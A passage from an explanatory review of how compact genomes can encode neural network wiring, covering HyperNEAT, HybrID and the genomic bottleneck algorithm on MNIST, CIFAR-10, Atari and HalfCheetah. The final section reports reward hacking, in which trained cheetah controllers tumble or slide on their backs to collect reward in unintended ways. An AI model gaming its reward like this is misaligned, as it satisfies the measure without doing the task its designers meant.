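| Target weights | All weights equal | Up to 80% of weights equal |
| Bit mirroring | All versions with 49 inputs | Some very small networks with random pairings |
| Four-legged robot | 0 or 1 faulty joints | 8 or 12 faulty joints |

HyperNEAT improved as the tasks became more regular, but only above a threshold. In bit mirroring, for example, placing outputs in matching columns gave it a significant advantage only when more than half of them matched. It also did well with random pairings in the larger networks, probably because every input still needed the same pattern of one active connection and many inactive ones. In smaller networks, this pattern repeated fewer times and HyperNEAT no longer had an advantage.

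HyperNEAT failed most clearly on the target weights task when 90 percent of the weights were equal. It gave every weight the common value within a few generations, but hundreds of generations later it still hadn't learned to make exceptions for the remaining 10 percent. The direct encoding caught up by adjusting those weights one at a time. This task favors direct encodings because changing one weight never alters the best value for another, whereas in a working controller it often does.

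Regularity helped HyperNEAT in the robot experiment. Its robots bounded with all four legs together or moved three legs in unison and the fourth in opposition, while most robots from the direct encodings flailed and tripped. One of the smaller CPPNs set 800 weights with only 26 links. Mutations could also improve all the legs at once. Among HyperNEAT offspring produced by mutation alone, 5.8 percent scored more than 20 times as high as their parents, compared with 0.35 and 0.21 percent for the two direct encodings. The scoring formula exaggerated small gains in distance, but it did so for every method.

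HyperNEAT can make some kinds of exceptions, including the three-legged pattern. In 23 of 25 such gaits, the odd leg's neurons lay at the top edge of the layout. When the researchers changed the order of the legs in the layout, a different leg usually became the exception. A CPPN can separate an edge from the rest with a simple function of position, but no such function can pick out scattered exceptions.

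### Adding exceptions to a rule

Clune and colleagues then tested HybrID, which evolves CPPNs for part of the run, converts each generated network into a list of weights, and then evolves each weight individually. On the robot task, HybrID beat both direct encodings at every level of regularity. It also beat HyperNEAT by 27 percent with 4 faulty joints, 64 percent with 8, and 44 percent with 12. The second phase generally kept the overall pattern and adjusted details, and in one run its only conspicuous change was a single strong connection.

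HybrID shows that the missing exceptions were useful, but it does not show that a small genome can contain them. After the switch, the robot's genome lists all 800 weights. Helms and Clune (2017), in *Improving HybrID*, kept the CPPN throughout evolution and added a separate correction to each weight:

weight = CPPN output + correction

All corrections start at zero, and evolution changes the CPPN and the corrections together. On the target weights problem, these CPPNs had a median of 24 nodes, compared with 86 when HyperNEAT worked alone, which suggests that the corrections were encoding much of the irregular part of the pattern. The genome still contained one correction for every weight, so it could be small only if most corrections stayed at zero and it stored just the others, each taking the space calculated above.

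Clune and colleagues suggested that learning during life might make these adjustments instead. The genome would then need to provide only the regular pattern and a way to learn the exceptions, which would no longer be innate. In the digit experiments, for example, gradient descent trained the final layers.

### When similar situations need different actions

Van den Berg and Whiteson (2013), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of HyperNEAT*, questioned how much HyperNEAT's earlier successes had shown. They searched for the smallest CPPN that could solve each of several benchmark tasks, and one hidden node was always enough. The CPPN in the worked example, with its single Gaussian, is also that size. When they made the tasks harder, HyperNEAT failed on every variant that required a more complex solution.

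Van den Berg and Whiteson attributed HyperNEAT's limits to fracture. In *Learning in Fractured Problems with Constructive Neural Network Algorithms*, Kohl (2009) calls a problem fractured if the correct action changes abruptly as an agent moves from one state to another. Strategic decisions are often fractured, since a small change in an opponent's position can make a completely different move correct. Balancing a pole is not very fractured, because a slightly larger tilt calls for a slightly stronger push. Kohl proposed that fracture is why NEAT struggles with strategic decisions. Van den Berg and Whiteson found evidence that HyperNEAT struggles more, because even modest fracture seems to require quite complex networks that it has difficulty discovering. They regarded irregularity as an extreme form of fracture and concluded that HyperNEAT's limits were more severe than earlier experiments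 had suggested.

This is partly a failure of search. A CPPN with enough nodes can represent abrupt changes, though it may need so many that it is no smaller than a list of weights. Evolution also has to find those nodes through mutations that disturb the rest of the pattern. A short mathematical description of the task doesn't guarantee success. In *On Scaling Coordinate-Based Neuroevolution* (2026), ES-HyperNEAT solved small logic problems but failed to reproduce a sine curve, with an average best score of 0.737 against a required 0.95. The generated network has to build the curve from its own neurons instead of using the short formula for a sine.

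One remedy is to give the CPPN a separate output for each kind of behavior. Schrum, Lehman and Risi (2016) did this in *Using Indirect Encoding of Multiple Brains to Produce Multimodal Behavior*, for simulated robots that had to combine skills such as following a corridor and visiting a series of locations. Each output generated the weights of a different network, and the robot switched between networks. The method addresses a weakness similar to the one van den Berg and Whiteson identified, though the paper does not present it as a reply to them. Across four tasks, the version with a separate network for each part of the task performed best, and ordinary HyperNEAT with one network performed worst.

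In the best version, the experimenters decided when the robot should switch, so part of the solution came from outside the genome. When the switching rule also had to evolve, the robots performed worse, although at least one such method beat the single network on every task. A few extra outputs can therefore provide a few sharply different behaviors with little added to the genome, but they would be an inefficient way to store hundreds of unrelated responses.

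In more recent tests, HyperNEAT also had trouble building on what it had already achieved. Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?*, evolved networks on logic problems that became harder in stages. HyperNEAT made some early progress and then fell behind the direct encodings. In a maze where a simple robot had to pass seven markers in order, NEAT reached about five on average and HyperNEAT about three. HyperNEAT did better in another maze, where heading straight for the goal led to a dead end. Its large jumps between behaviors helped it escape, while a standard reinforcement learning method got stuck. This advantage disappeared with a more complicated robot body or a larger maze with several traps.

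### Atari games and the number of inputs

An encoding that makes poor use of individual weights can still be valuable when there are too many weights to evolve separately. *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* (Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues, 2014) compared HyperNEAT with three direct encodings on 61 video games. The direct encodings were NEAT and two methods that kept the network's structure fixed and evolved only the weights, one by ordinary mutation and recombination and the other by CMA-ES, a more elaborate sampling method.

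The experiments used three kinds of input: the positions of hand-identified objects, the pixels of a reduced screen image, and random noise unrelated to the events on screen. A network could still score points with noise because the games always started the same way and the noise sequence was repeatable, so it could associate particular noise patterns with useful actions. The table gives each method's average score in standard deviations above or below the mean for each game.

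| Input | HyperNEAT | NEAT | Mutation and recombination | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Noise | −0.78 | 0.09 | −0.12 | Not run |
| Pixels | −0.46 | Not run | Not run | Not run |

NEAT had the highest average with objects, but its lead over HyperNEAT was not statistically significant. With noise, NEAT was significantly better than HyperNEAT. That result fits the counting argument, because the useful associations were arbitrary and had little regularity to exploit.

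HyperNEAT was the only method that ran with pixel input. Those networks had over 900,000 weights. Direct encodings list every weight in the genome, and recombining genomes that long took too much computation. HyperNEAT recombined only the small CPPNs that generate the weights. Its scores with pixel input were not significantly better than its scores with noise input, so although the compact genome made the search possible, the experiment did not show that it led to skilled play.

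Other methods soon overtook these results. In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a reinforcement learning system that used gradient descent to learn 49 Atari games from pixels. In 2020 its successor Agent57 exceeded the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual test set. Evolutionary methods improved too, and Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) used a simple genetic algorithm to train large networks on Atari in about four hours on one desktop computer, so evolving a network to play from pixels no longer required a CPPN.

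Their genetic algorithm also used a compact encoding that shrank some networks by a factor of up to 10,000. A computer's random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called a seed. The genome consists of one seed for the initial weights and another for each later mutation, and the decoder replays them in order. The resulting weights have no visible symmetry or repetition, but their description is short. This method cannot produce every possible weight matrix either. It works because enough weight settings lead to good play that selection can find some among those the seeds generate.

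In *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2019) reduced the size of the network that had to be evolved. Their system learned a compact code for the screen as it played, and evolved networks of 6 to 18 neurons to choose actions from that code. On a selection of games, the results were comparable to those of networks with a hundred times as many neurons. The evolved networks could be this small because much of the visual processing was learned.

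### A rat's fear of fox odor

This implies that a general rule for innate behavior takes much less genetic information to specify than an arbitrary exception. A rat's innate fear of fox odor seems to challenge this, because fox odor is only one of an enormous number of smells, and nothing about the smell itself makes it frightening.

The wiring of the rat's nose lets the genome specify this exception with far fewer bits. Rats have over a thousand kinds of odor receptor, and each sensory neuron normally produces only one kind. Neurons with the same kind are scattered over a broad area of the nose, but their fibers meet at the same few spots in the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to process smells. Choosing one of 1,000 receptor kinds takes about 10 bits. If the genome also had to choose one of 100 destinations in the brain, it would need 7 more. Fox odor contains many chemicals,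 but even choosing a set of five receptor kinds would take only about 43 bits.

Listing the individual neurons would take far more bits. With ten million sensory neurons and a thousand kinds of receptor, about 10,000 neurons would share each kind. At 23 bits per address, the list for one kind would take 230,000 bits. A rule based only on position, like a CPPN's, could not easily replace this list because the neurons are scattered.

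These figures include only the information needed to choose a connection, not the DNA needed to build it. The coding sequence of a receptor gene has roughly 1,000 nucleotides, which can hold up to 2,000 bits, and growing the fibers to the right place requires other genes. But the rat also uses its receptors to detect other smells, and many circuits share the machinery that guides fibers. Once these parts exist, a specific fear may need only a small addition to the genome.

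An innate fear of the sight of a fox would be harder to specify. No cell in the eye responds only to foxes, so the genome would need to specify a detector that combines signals from many cells and works for foxes at different distances and angles. The mouse's response to a looming shape is simpler because the same rule for detecting a dark area that grows quickly can apply throughout the upper part of its view.

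## The genomic bottleneck algorithm and how its networks perform before training

The genomic bottleneck algorithm, which Shuvaev and colleagues first posted in 2021 and published in final form in 2024, gives artificial neurons labels. Odor receptors work as labels in a rat's nose, where neurons with the same receptor can follow the same connection rule wherever they lie. In the algorithm, a small network called the g-network serves as the genome. It receives the labels of two neurons in the larger p-network, which performs the task, and returns the weight of the connection between them.

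Each label is a string of binary digits. Shuvaev and colleagues compare each digit to a surface molecule that a neuron either has or lacks. Growing nerve fibers use such molecules to recognize their targets. The g-network stands in for the rules about which combinations of molecules lead neurons to connect, although its designers did not intend it as a realistic model of development.

### From labels to weights

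The simplest p-network classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It has 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image), 800 hidden neurons and ten outputs. Each neuron's label has ten bits, which is enough to distinguish 1,024 neurons.

A pixel's label uses five binary digits for its column and five for its row, both written in Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ by exactly one digit. Going from 15 to 16 changes all five digits in ordinary binary (01111 to 10000) but only one in Gray code (01000 to 11000). Neighboring pixels therefore have almost identical labels, which makes it easier for the g-network to give them similar weights. The order of the hidden neurons has no meaning, so their labels are ordinary binary numbers from 1 to 800.

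For example, if the columns and rows are numbered from zero, the pixel in column 15 and row 3 has the label 01000 00010. Hidden neuron 5 has the label 0000000101. To find the weight between them, the computer enters these 20 digits into the g-network, which outputs the weight as a single number. It repeats this for all 627,200 pairs of a pixel and a hidden neuron. Another g-network generates the weights between the hidden neurons and the outputs, and a third generates the hidden neurons' biases. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to the sum of its inputs.

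The Gray code gives the g-network some information about the image's layout, much as the experimenter's arrangement of neurons does in HyperNEAT. But a digit in a label could also represent something other than position, such as which of two types a hidden neuron belongs to, with each type following different wiring rules.

Shuvaev and colleagues express the goal as minimizing

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

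where G is the genome, E₀(G) is the p-network's error before any training of its own, and H(G) is the amount of information in the genome. The constant γ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for a smaller genome. In practice, they use the number of parameters as a substitute for H(G). They choose a size for the g-network in advance, minimize the error for that size, and then compare several sizes.

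### One training cycle

The obvious way to train a g-network is to let gradient descent pass the p-network's errors all the way back to it. Shuvaev and colleagues found this inefficient, because the computer would have to generate the entire p-network again for every small batch of images. They alternated between the two networks instead. On MNIST, one cycle has four steps:

1. The g-networks generate the p-network's weights.
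2. Gradient descent trains the p-network on 10,000 images, a sixth of the training set.
3. Gradient descent trains the g-networks to reproduce the p-network's new weights. The inputs are pairs of labels, and the correct answers are the weights. For the largest layer, each cycle uses a sample of 100,000 weights.
4. The g-networks generate a complete new set of weights, which replaces the trained ones and starts the next cycle.

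The researchers ran 500 cycles. They measured innate performance by testing a newly generated p-network on images that had played no part in training.

The repetition matters because a small g-network can reproduce only some of the sets of weights that solve a task. If the p-network trained to completion on its own, it would probably end up with weights that the g-network could copy only badly. Instead, each round of training is short and starts from weights that the g-network has just produced, which favors solutions that the g-network can reproduce. Step 3 measures the difference between two sets of weights, not the number of misread digits, so a fairly close copy may still perform badly. The next round of training can correct the errors that affect the task.

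Good performance at "birth" takes a lot of earlier training. Over 500 cycles, the successive p-networks process five million images, equivalent to about 83 passes through the training set, while ordinary training of the same network takes about 20 passes. A newly generated p-network has not been trained itself, but its genome reflects what its predecessors learned.

### A gradual handover for deep networks

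The procedure needed a change for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten categories, such as airplanes, cats and cars. The p-network has nine layers, and 18 g-networks generate its parameters, one for the weights and one for the biases of each layer. The g-networks start out random and generate p-networks that cannot learn. Errors grow from layer to layer until the neurons output only zeros, and gradient descent then cannot determine how to change the weights.

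Shuvaev and colleagues solved this by mixing two sets of weights at the start of each cycle:

Wₙ = ε(n) · Wₙ₋₁ + [1 − ε(n)] · Ŵₙ₋₁

Here Wₙ₋₁ is the p-network's weights after training in the previous cycle, Ŵₙ₋₁ is the g-networks' copy of them, and ε(n) = e^(−n/20). In cycle 1, about 95 percent of each starting weight comes from the trained network. The share falls to 37 percent by cycle 20, 5 percent by cycle 60 and less than 1 percent by cycle 100.

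In the early cycles, most of what the p-network has learned bypasses the genome, which gives the g-networks time to learn from a working p-network. For most of the 500 cycles, almost nothing bypasses the genome, so the final innate performance does not depend on the bypass. Each CIFAR-10 cycle includes ten full passes through the training images, or 5,000 in total.

### Learned weights change the genome

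The algorithm is Lamarckian, after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. In step 3, the weights that one p-network learned become the target for the next one's genome. This feedback removes the transmission limit. The algorithm also uses gradient descent in both the outer and inner loops, while evolution has no gradient to follow.

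Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback is biologically unrealistic and say they used gradients for efficiency. They argue that the net effect is still similar to Darwinian evolution, and compare it to the Baldwin effect, in which natural selection may favor mutations that make a behavior increasingly innate if animals benefit from learning it quickly. The behavior can then look as if descendants had inherited what their ancestors learned.

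The comparison with the Baldwin effect is loose, because there helpful mutations have to arise by chance and selection acts only on the animals' survival and reproduction, whereas the g-network receives a target value for each weight in its sample. The experiments can therefore show that a small genome with good innate performance exists, but not that natural selection would produce it.

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, criticized earlier models, including one with a compression step, for passing learned weights to the next generation. In their own simulations, each network trained briefly, and its score after training determined its chance of reproducing. Its offspring inherited the weights it had before training, with small random changes. One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time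 steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks had no innate ability at this task. Without training, they kept the pole up for about five steps, compared with seven for random networks. On a different task, evolution made later learning about ten times as fast.

Midler and Vazquez also ran a standard genetic algorithm, which selected networks for their performance without training. Those networks balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps, so innate performance on this task does not require Lamarckian inheritance. The two methods selected for different things, and both used a direct encoding, so neither tested a small genome. The editorial assessment in the journal *eLife* called the study's evidence incomplete and questioned how far its models differed from earlier ones.

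### Counting the parameters

Shuvaev and colleagues call their largest MNIST genome GN30. Each of its two main g-networks has 20 inputs, hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons, and one output. Every neuron after the inputs has one weight for each neuron in the previous layer, plus a bias.

| Part of the genome | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from pixels to hidden neurons | (20 × 30 + 30) + (30 × 10 + 10) + (10 + 1) | 951 |
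| Weights from hidden neurons to outputs | The same | 951 |
| Biases of the hidden neurons | (10 × 5 + 5) + (5 + 1) | 61 |
| Biases of the outputs | Stored directly | 10 |
| Total | | 1,973 |

The genome lists the ten output biases directly because a network to generate them would need more than ten parameters. The p-network has 784 × 800 + 800 × 10 weights and 810 biases, or 636,010 parameters. Dividing this by the genome's 1,973 parameters gives a compression ratio of 322.

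Almost all the saving comes from the pixel layer, where the g-network generates 627,200 weights from 951 parameters, a ratio of about 660. The g-network for the output layer has the same number of parameters but generates only 8,000 weights, a ratio of about 8.

The count leaves out the neurons' labels, which a computer can generate by counting, and the arrangement of the p-network into layers. For CIFAR-10, this arrangement contains a lot of knowledge about images. The p-network is convolutional, so it applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Its 1.37 million parameters already describe a much larger number of connections compactly, and the g-networks compress those parameters further.

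### Recognizing images without training

Guessing gives 10 percent accuracy on both image collections. The table combines results from the text and figures of Shuvaev and colleagues.

| Task | Compression ratio | Innate accuracy | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 322 | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 470 | 91% | 98% |
| MNIST | 1,038 | about 80% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92 | 76% | 89% |
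| CIFAR-10 | 146 | 72% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 361 | 56% | 89% |

The MNIST result at 322-fold compression is impressive, though the drop in accuracy from 98 to 94 percent triples the errors. Starting with an unnecessarily large p-network doesn't fully explain the result. A network with no hidden layer, which connects every pixel directly to the ten outputs, has 7,850 parameters and typically reaches about 92 percent. GN30 does slightly better with a quarter as many parameters.

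Evolved HyperNEAT networks had averaged only 23.9 percent on the same digits without learning. We cannot tell from this difference whether labels are a better encoding than coordinates, because the g-networks were also trained with a gradient and learned from weights trained on the full set of images.

To find out whether the g-networks had captured the arrangement of the weights or only their general range of sizes, the researchers shuffled the generated weights before testing the network. Its accuracy fell to 10 percent, although it still learned faster than a network with ordinary random weights. The innate ability therefore depended on which neurons each weight connected.

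Shuvaev and colleagues also looked for the main patterns in the weights from the pixels to the hidden neurons. Describing these weights took fewer dimensions in the compressed network than in an ordinary trained one. The compressed network's patterns seemed to resemble Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges at a particular angle, while the ordinary network's looked more like detectors for individual digits. A small genome could plausibly specify edge detectors, because each one can help recognize many different digits.

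The researchers also report excellent compression on two larger image collections, ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 categories, and Caltech-256. The details are in an appendix, and the article itself gives no accuracy or compression ratio for either. The CIFAR-10 results are more informative about how the method handles harder images, and they show larger losses. Even at 92-fold compression, the error rate rises from 11 to 24 percent.

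Some of the loss at high compression may come from the design of the g-network rather than the size of the genome. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the g-network with a genome that groups neurons into cell types and draws each weight at random from a range set for each pair of types. On both MNIST and CIFAR, innate performance was better with the g-network at low compression and with the cell-type genome at high compression.

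Shuvaev and colleagues also put the survival advantage of innate ability into a simple model:

p(t + 1) = p(t) · [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

Here p(t) is the probability that an animal is still alive at time t, c(t) is the fraction of its answers that are correct, and α is the danger of a wrong answer. If α is 0.1, an animal that starts at 94 percent correct has a 0.6 percent chance of dying in the first period, while one that guesses has a 9 percent chance. Within several dozen generations of the simulation, animals with high innate performance completely replaced those that had to learn everything. This result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, which include no disadvantage to being born capable. The researchers note that the model does not explain why many mammals are helpless for so long after birth.

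### Video games and a simulated cheetah

Animals are rarely told the correct answer, so the researchers also compressed networks trained by reinforcement learning. For the Atari game BeamRider, the p-network has 3.3 million parameters. It takes the screen's pixels as input and selects one of nine actions, such as moving left or firing. At 492-fold compression, it scored nearly as well in its first game as the trained network.

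Shuvaev and colleagues then tried ratios of up to 4,120 on BeamRider and found that initial performance remained nearly perfect up to about 3,570, where the genome has only about 900 parameters. Results were similar for Space Invaders, but they tested ratios only up to 2,855. The often-quoted figure of about 3,500-fold compression therefore applies only to BeamRider.

The BeamRider result is less striking than its ratio makes it seem, because several hundred games of ordinary training only about doubled the uncompressed network's score. A compressed network that had captured nothing useful might therefore still score about half as much as a trained one. The comparison across ratios also averaged scores over the first five games, so they may reflect a little learning.

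HalfCheetah tests movement rather than vision. The network receives 17 measurements of a simulated two-legged body and sets the forces at its six joints. The reward increases with forward speed and decreases with the force used. A network with random weights mostly flails in place. With 4.9-fold compression, the generated network ran well from the first episode, close to the level that training eventually reached. Initial performance declined only modestly at higher compression ratios. The generated network's gait was also more conventional than the tumbling and sliding that training without compression often produced.

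The compression ratio is much lower for HalfCheetah (4.9) than for BeamRider (3,570), mainly because the BeamRider p-network is over 500 times as large. The HalfCheetah p-network has only 6,092 parameters, and its genome has about 1,240, which is more than the smallest successful genome for BeamRider. A compression ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much behavior a genome specifies unless the size and task of the p-network are also known.

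### Hypernetworks, pruning and low-rank storage

The g-network is a kind of hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another. David Ha, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le introduced the term in 2016 and used gradient descent to train both networks together. A CPPN in HyperNEAT also generates another network's weights, but evolution sets the CPPN's parameters.

According to Shuvaev and colleagues, the important difference between the g-network and Ha's method is how much the genome must store for each neuron. They describe Ha's hypernetworks as learning a low-rank form of the weight matrix, in which each neuron has a list of D numbers for its outgoing connections and another for its incoming ones. Multiplying the matching numbers in one neuron's outgoing list and another's incoming list, then adding the products, gives the weight of the connection between them. For 1,000 neurons and D = 10,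 this takes 20,000 numbers instead of a million. However, the storage still grows in proportion to the number of neurons. For the human cortex, even one bit per neuron would exceed Shuvaev and colleagues' figure for the whole genome.

Pruning removes the connections that contribute least. It can often eliminate 90 percent of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy, but the genome still has to list the remaining connections and their locations. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that a list of the cortex's connections, which are already sparse, would take about 260 terabytes. In their 2021 version, they added that pruned networks are typically difficult to train. They also discussed "winning tickets", small subnetworks that can learn a task well on their own if they start from the right weights. These subnetworks do not perform well before training, so they are not examples of innate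 ability.

| Method | What it stores | How storage grows with the number of neurons, N |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | Every weight | N² |
| Pruning | The remaining connections and their addresses | Number of connections × its logarithm |
| Low-rank storage | D numbers per neuron | N × D |
| g-network | The parameters of one small network | At least log N |

The last row is the method's most ambitious claim. Labels need log₂ N digits to distinguish N neurons, and the genome doesn't have to store the labels. Doubling the number of neurons adds one digit to each label, so the g-network needs only two more inputs. For 1,024 neurons, a g-network with 20 inputs and GN30's hidden layers has 951 parameters. For about a million neurons, it needs 40 inputs and has 1,551 parameters, while the number of possible connections rises from a million to a trillion.

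This calculation gives the size of a g-network that can assign a weight to every pair of neurons, but it does not show that those weights would be useful. A harder task may need a wiring pattern with a longer description, in which case the g-network's hidden layers would also have to grow. Slow genome growth is not unique to this method, since HyperNEAT's genome need not grow at all as neurons are added.

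*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) used a g-network that does store numbers for each neuron. The p-network is a chain of identical modules. It receives a stream of ones and zeros and has to report, for example, whether the last n digits contain an odd number of ones, for every n up to a limit. Each time the network learns to handle one length, the researchers add a module for the next. The g-network generates only the weights between modules. It receives the indices of the two neurons and the module, and learns ten features for each.

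With 80 neurons per module, a network that handles lengths up to 40 has about 243,000 weights between modules. Based on the dimensions Hamidi and colleagues give, a g-network could generate these weights from roughly 3,000 parameters, most of them in the lists of features. The number of g-network parameters stayed almost constant as the task became longer and grew much more slowly with module size than the number of parameters under direct training. In modules with fewer than 60 neurons, the generated weights were also more robust to random changes.

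This version trains the g-network end to end, so it does not copy learned weights into the genome. The genome still changes in response to a gradient calculated from the p-network's errors, which is not how animals' genomes change. The experiment also does not measure innate performance, because the connections that read out the answers train along with the g-network.

### How the ratios compare with the cortex

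The best compression ratios in these experiments are between two and four orders of magnitude, compared with the five to six that separate the human genome from a list of the cortex's connections. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, Koulakov, one of the researchers, said that the cortex can hold about 280 terabytes, 400,000 times as much as the genome, and that technology cannot yet match that compression. The 400,000-fold ratio is about 110 times the BeamRider ratio and about 4,300 times the best CIFAR-10 ratio.

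The two kinds of ratio also use different units, bits for the cortex and parameters for the experiments. If every parameter is stored in 32 bits, GN30 takes up about 63,000 bits and the ratio is still 322. But trained networks often work with much less precise weights. If four bits per weight were enough for the p-network, a full list of its weights would take 2.5 million bits, only 40 times as many as GN30 at 32 bits per parameter. Storing the g-network less precisely would raise the ratio again, provided the weights it generated still worked.

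A larger p-network can also raise the compression ratio without adding any ability. If the MNIST network had 80,000 hidden neurons instead of 800, it would have 63.6 million parameters, while the longer labels would increase GN30 to only 2,428. The compression ratio would then be about 26,000, even if the network's innate ability to read digits were unchanged.

The same caution applies to the ratio for the cortex, which compares the genome with a list of every connection, including those the genome may leave to chance or learning. Evolution may not have had to compress all of that information to produce the behaviors an animal has at birth.

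## Whether compression makes innate behavior generalize

Shuvaev and colleagues hypothesized that squeezing a network's wiring through a small genome extracts the most useful features. The size limit would then act as a regularizer, a constraint that discourages a network from fitting accidental details of its training examples. In a news release from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Zador asks whether the genome's limited capacity might be "a feature, not a bug". According to the release, this limit could be why we learn quickly.

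A storage limit removes whatever takes many bits to describe, whether or not it is accidental. Suppose a bird species lives among 1,000 kinds of berry, and all the red ones are poisonous except 20. The rule about red takes only a few bits, but each exception takes about ten (log₂ 1,000), so a genome with 50 bits to spare can hold the rule and perhaps four exceptions. The species is better off without the other 16 if they are flukes from a few unusual seasons, but if they are real, it loses 16 safe foods.

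The hypothesis that compression makes innate behavior generalize could mean that a compressed network performs better before any learning, that it learns faster, or that its inherited wiring transfers better to new conditions. Better initial performance raises the first point of the learning curve, while faster learning makes the curve steeper from the same level of performance. Better transfer appears only when the task or surroundings change.

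### A better start without faster learning

The compressed CIFAR-10 networks started out ahead of randomly initialized ones, with innate accuracy of up to 76 percent. To test whether they also learned faster, Shuvaev and colleagues shifted each compressed network's learning curve sideways until its first point lay on the curve of a network that had started from random weights. The curves coincided from that point on. The genome had replaced the early part of training but had no effect on how fast the network improved afterward, which surprised the researchers.

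This is evidence against the suggestion that a limited genome helps us learn quickly, although one image task is a narrow test. Other experiments produced faster learning without innate ability. The MNIST networks with shuffled weights started at chance but still learned faster than usual. In Midler and Vazquez's simulations, selection sped up learning on one task about tenfold without a small genome.

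The better start is not evidence of regularization either. A regularizer should improve performance on new examples, but on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger genomes gave higher innate accuracy on new images, and ordinary trained networks did even better. Any benefit of a small genome would have to appear on a different task.

### Transfer to clothes and house numbers

The first transfer test used Fashion-MNIST, which contains small gray images of clothing in ten categories, in the same format as the digits. A network that started with weights from the digit genome learned to classify clothes somewhat more slowly than one that started with random weights. Shuvaev and colleagues suspected that it had overfitted to digits, because both tasks are too simple to require general knowledge about images. In their 2022 version, they also showed that a network given all the trained digit weights, without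 compression, learned more slowly than one starting from scratch. Transfer from clothes to digits failed in the same way. Apparently, nothing learned on either task helped with the other, so we can conclude little about compression from the failure.

Training on CIFAR-10 helped more with Street View House Numbers, a collection of color images of house numbers. A network starting from random weights needed about 20 passes through the training images to learn this task, while one starting from the weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10 needed about one. Weights generated by the g-networks worked as well as the copied weights, but no better, although the genome had 92 times fewer parameters. The benefit of training on CIFAR-10 therefore survives heavy compression, but this result does not show that compression improves transfer.

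Compression helped when the researchers transferred only the early layers and gave the rest random weights. The network reached 50 percent accuracy after about 3.2 passes when its first layer had generated weights, and after 4.8 when that layer had copied ones. Generated weights were also better when the researchers transferred the first two layers, and both differences were statistically significant. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning compared with random weights, probably because those layers are specific to the CIFAR-10 categories. Shuvaev and colleagues compare this to animals, whose early visual systems are similar across species while later stages are more specialized.

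However, the genome barely compresses the first layer. Each layer's weights come from a separate g-network with 1,571 parameters, but the layers differ greatly in size. The table uses the layer sizes of the standard design the researchers adopted, and those sizes add up to exactly the total they report.

| Part of the CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Parameters in the genome | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
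| Layer 1 (weights) | 2,592 | 1,571 | 1.6 |
| Layers 1 and 2 (weights) | 85,536 | 3,142 | 27 |
| Layer 5 (weights) | 331,776 | 1,571 | 211 |
| Whole network, with biases | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92 |

The faster learning with layer 1 is hard to attribute to compression, because that layer was compressed so little. The result for the first two layers is better evidence, but the generated and copied weights also differed in other ways. The g-networks had learned from 5,000 passes through CIFAR-10, far more than a network normally needs. They also received the positions within each filter in Gray code, which favors filters whose neighboring weights are similar. Training an uncompressed network for as long would help separate these explanations.

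In the reverse direction, from house numbers to CIFAR-10, transfer again sped up learning, but the speedup did not differ significantly between generated and copied weights. In these image experiments, compression therefore improved transfer only for early layers and only from CIFAR-10 to house numbers.

### A simulated cheetah that runs instead of tumbling

The HalfCheetah reward depends only on speed and force, so posture doesn't affect it. After several thousand episodes of training, uncompressed networks sometimes made the cheetah run normally, but more often it tumbled on its head or flipped over and slid on its back. In one example, it slid on its chin part of the time. These gaits often earned about as much reward as running. Shuvaev and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend.

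The compressed networks ran conventionally from the first episode and did not take up tumbling or flipping as they continued to train. The researchers then increased gravity by 50 percent, as a rough substitute for changes in an animal's body size over its life. The compressed network performed poorly at first, so its innate skill did not carry over directly. But it improved over several hundred episodes, much faster than uncompressed networks that had trained under normal gravity. Shuvaev and colleagues conclude that compression discouraged overfitting. They think the uncompressed networks first had to unlearn tricks that did not work in higher gravity.

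The evidence comes from few runs, with only four behind the learning curves under normal gravity. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) repeated training with hundreds of random seeds and found that results on simulated bodies of this kind vary a lot. Four runs can still be informative about a difference as stark as running versus tumbling. If a quarter of uncompressed runs end in ordinary running, the chance of four out of four doing so is 0.4 percent. If half do, the chance is 6 percent. This calculation assumes four separately trained genomes, since a single genome would give the same initial gait to every network it generated.

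Having few parameters does not by itself produce a normal gait. Mania and colleagues matched the best methods of the time with linear controllers, which set the force at each joint to a weighted sum of the measurements. For HalfCheetah, such a controller has only 17 × 6 = 102 weights, about a twelfth as many parameters as the compressed cheetah's genome. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, describes the gaits found this way for a simulated humanoid as rather peculiar, though a humanoid's gait is only indirect evidence about the cheetah's. Recht suspects that success on these benchmarks has more to do with exploiting approximations in the simulator than with learning to walk sensibly.

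How the g-network compresses may matter more than how much it compresses. It tends to give neurons with similar labels similar weights, which could favor smooth, coordinated movement. It also copies each trained network imperfectly, so gaits that depend on precisely tuned weights would tend to break down from one cycle to the next, leaving sturdier ones. If imperfect copying is the reason, adding random noise to the weights in every cycle might lead to ordinary running without any compression.

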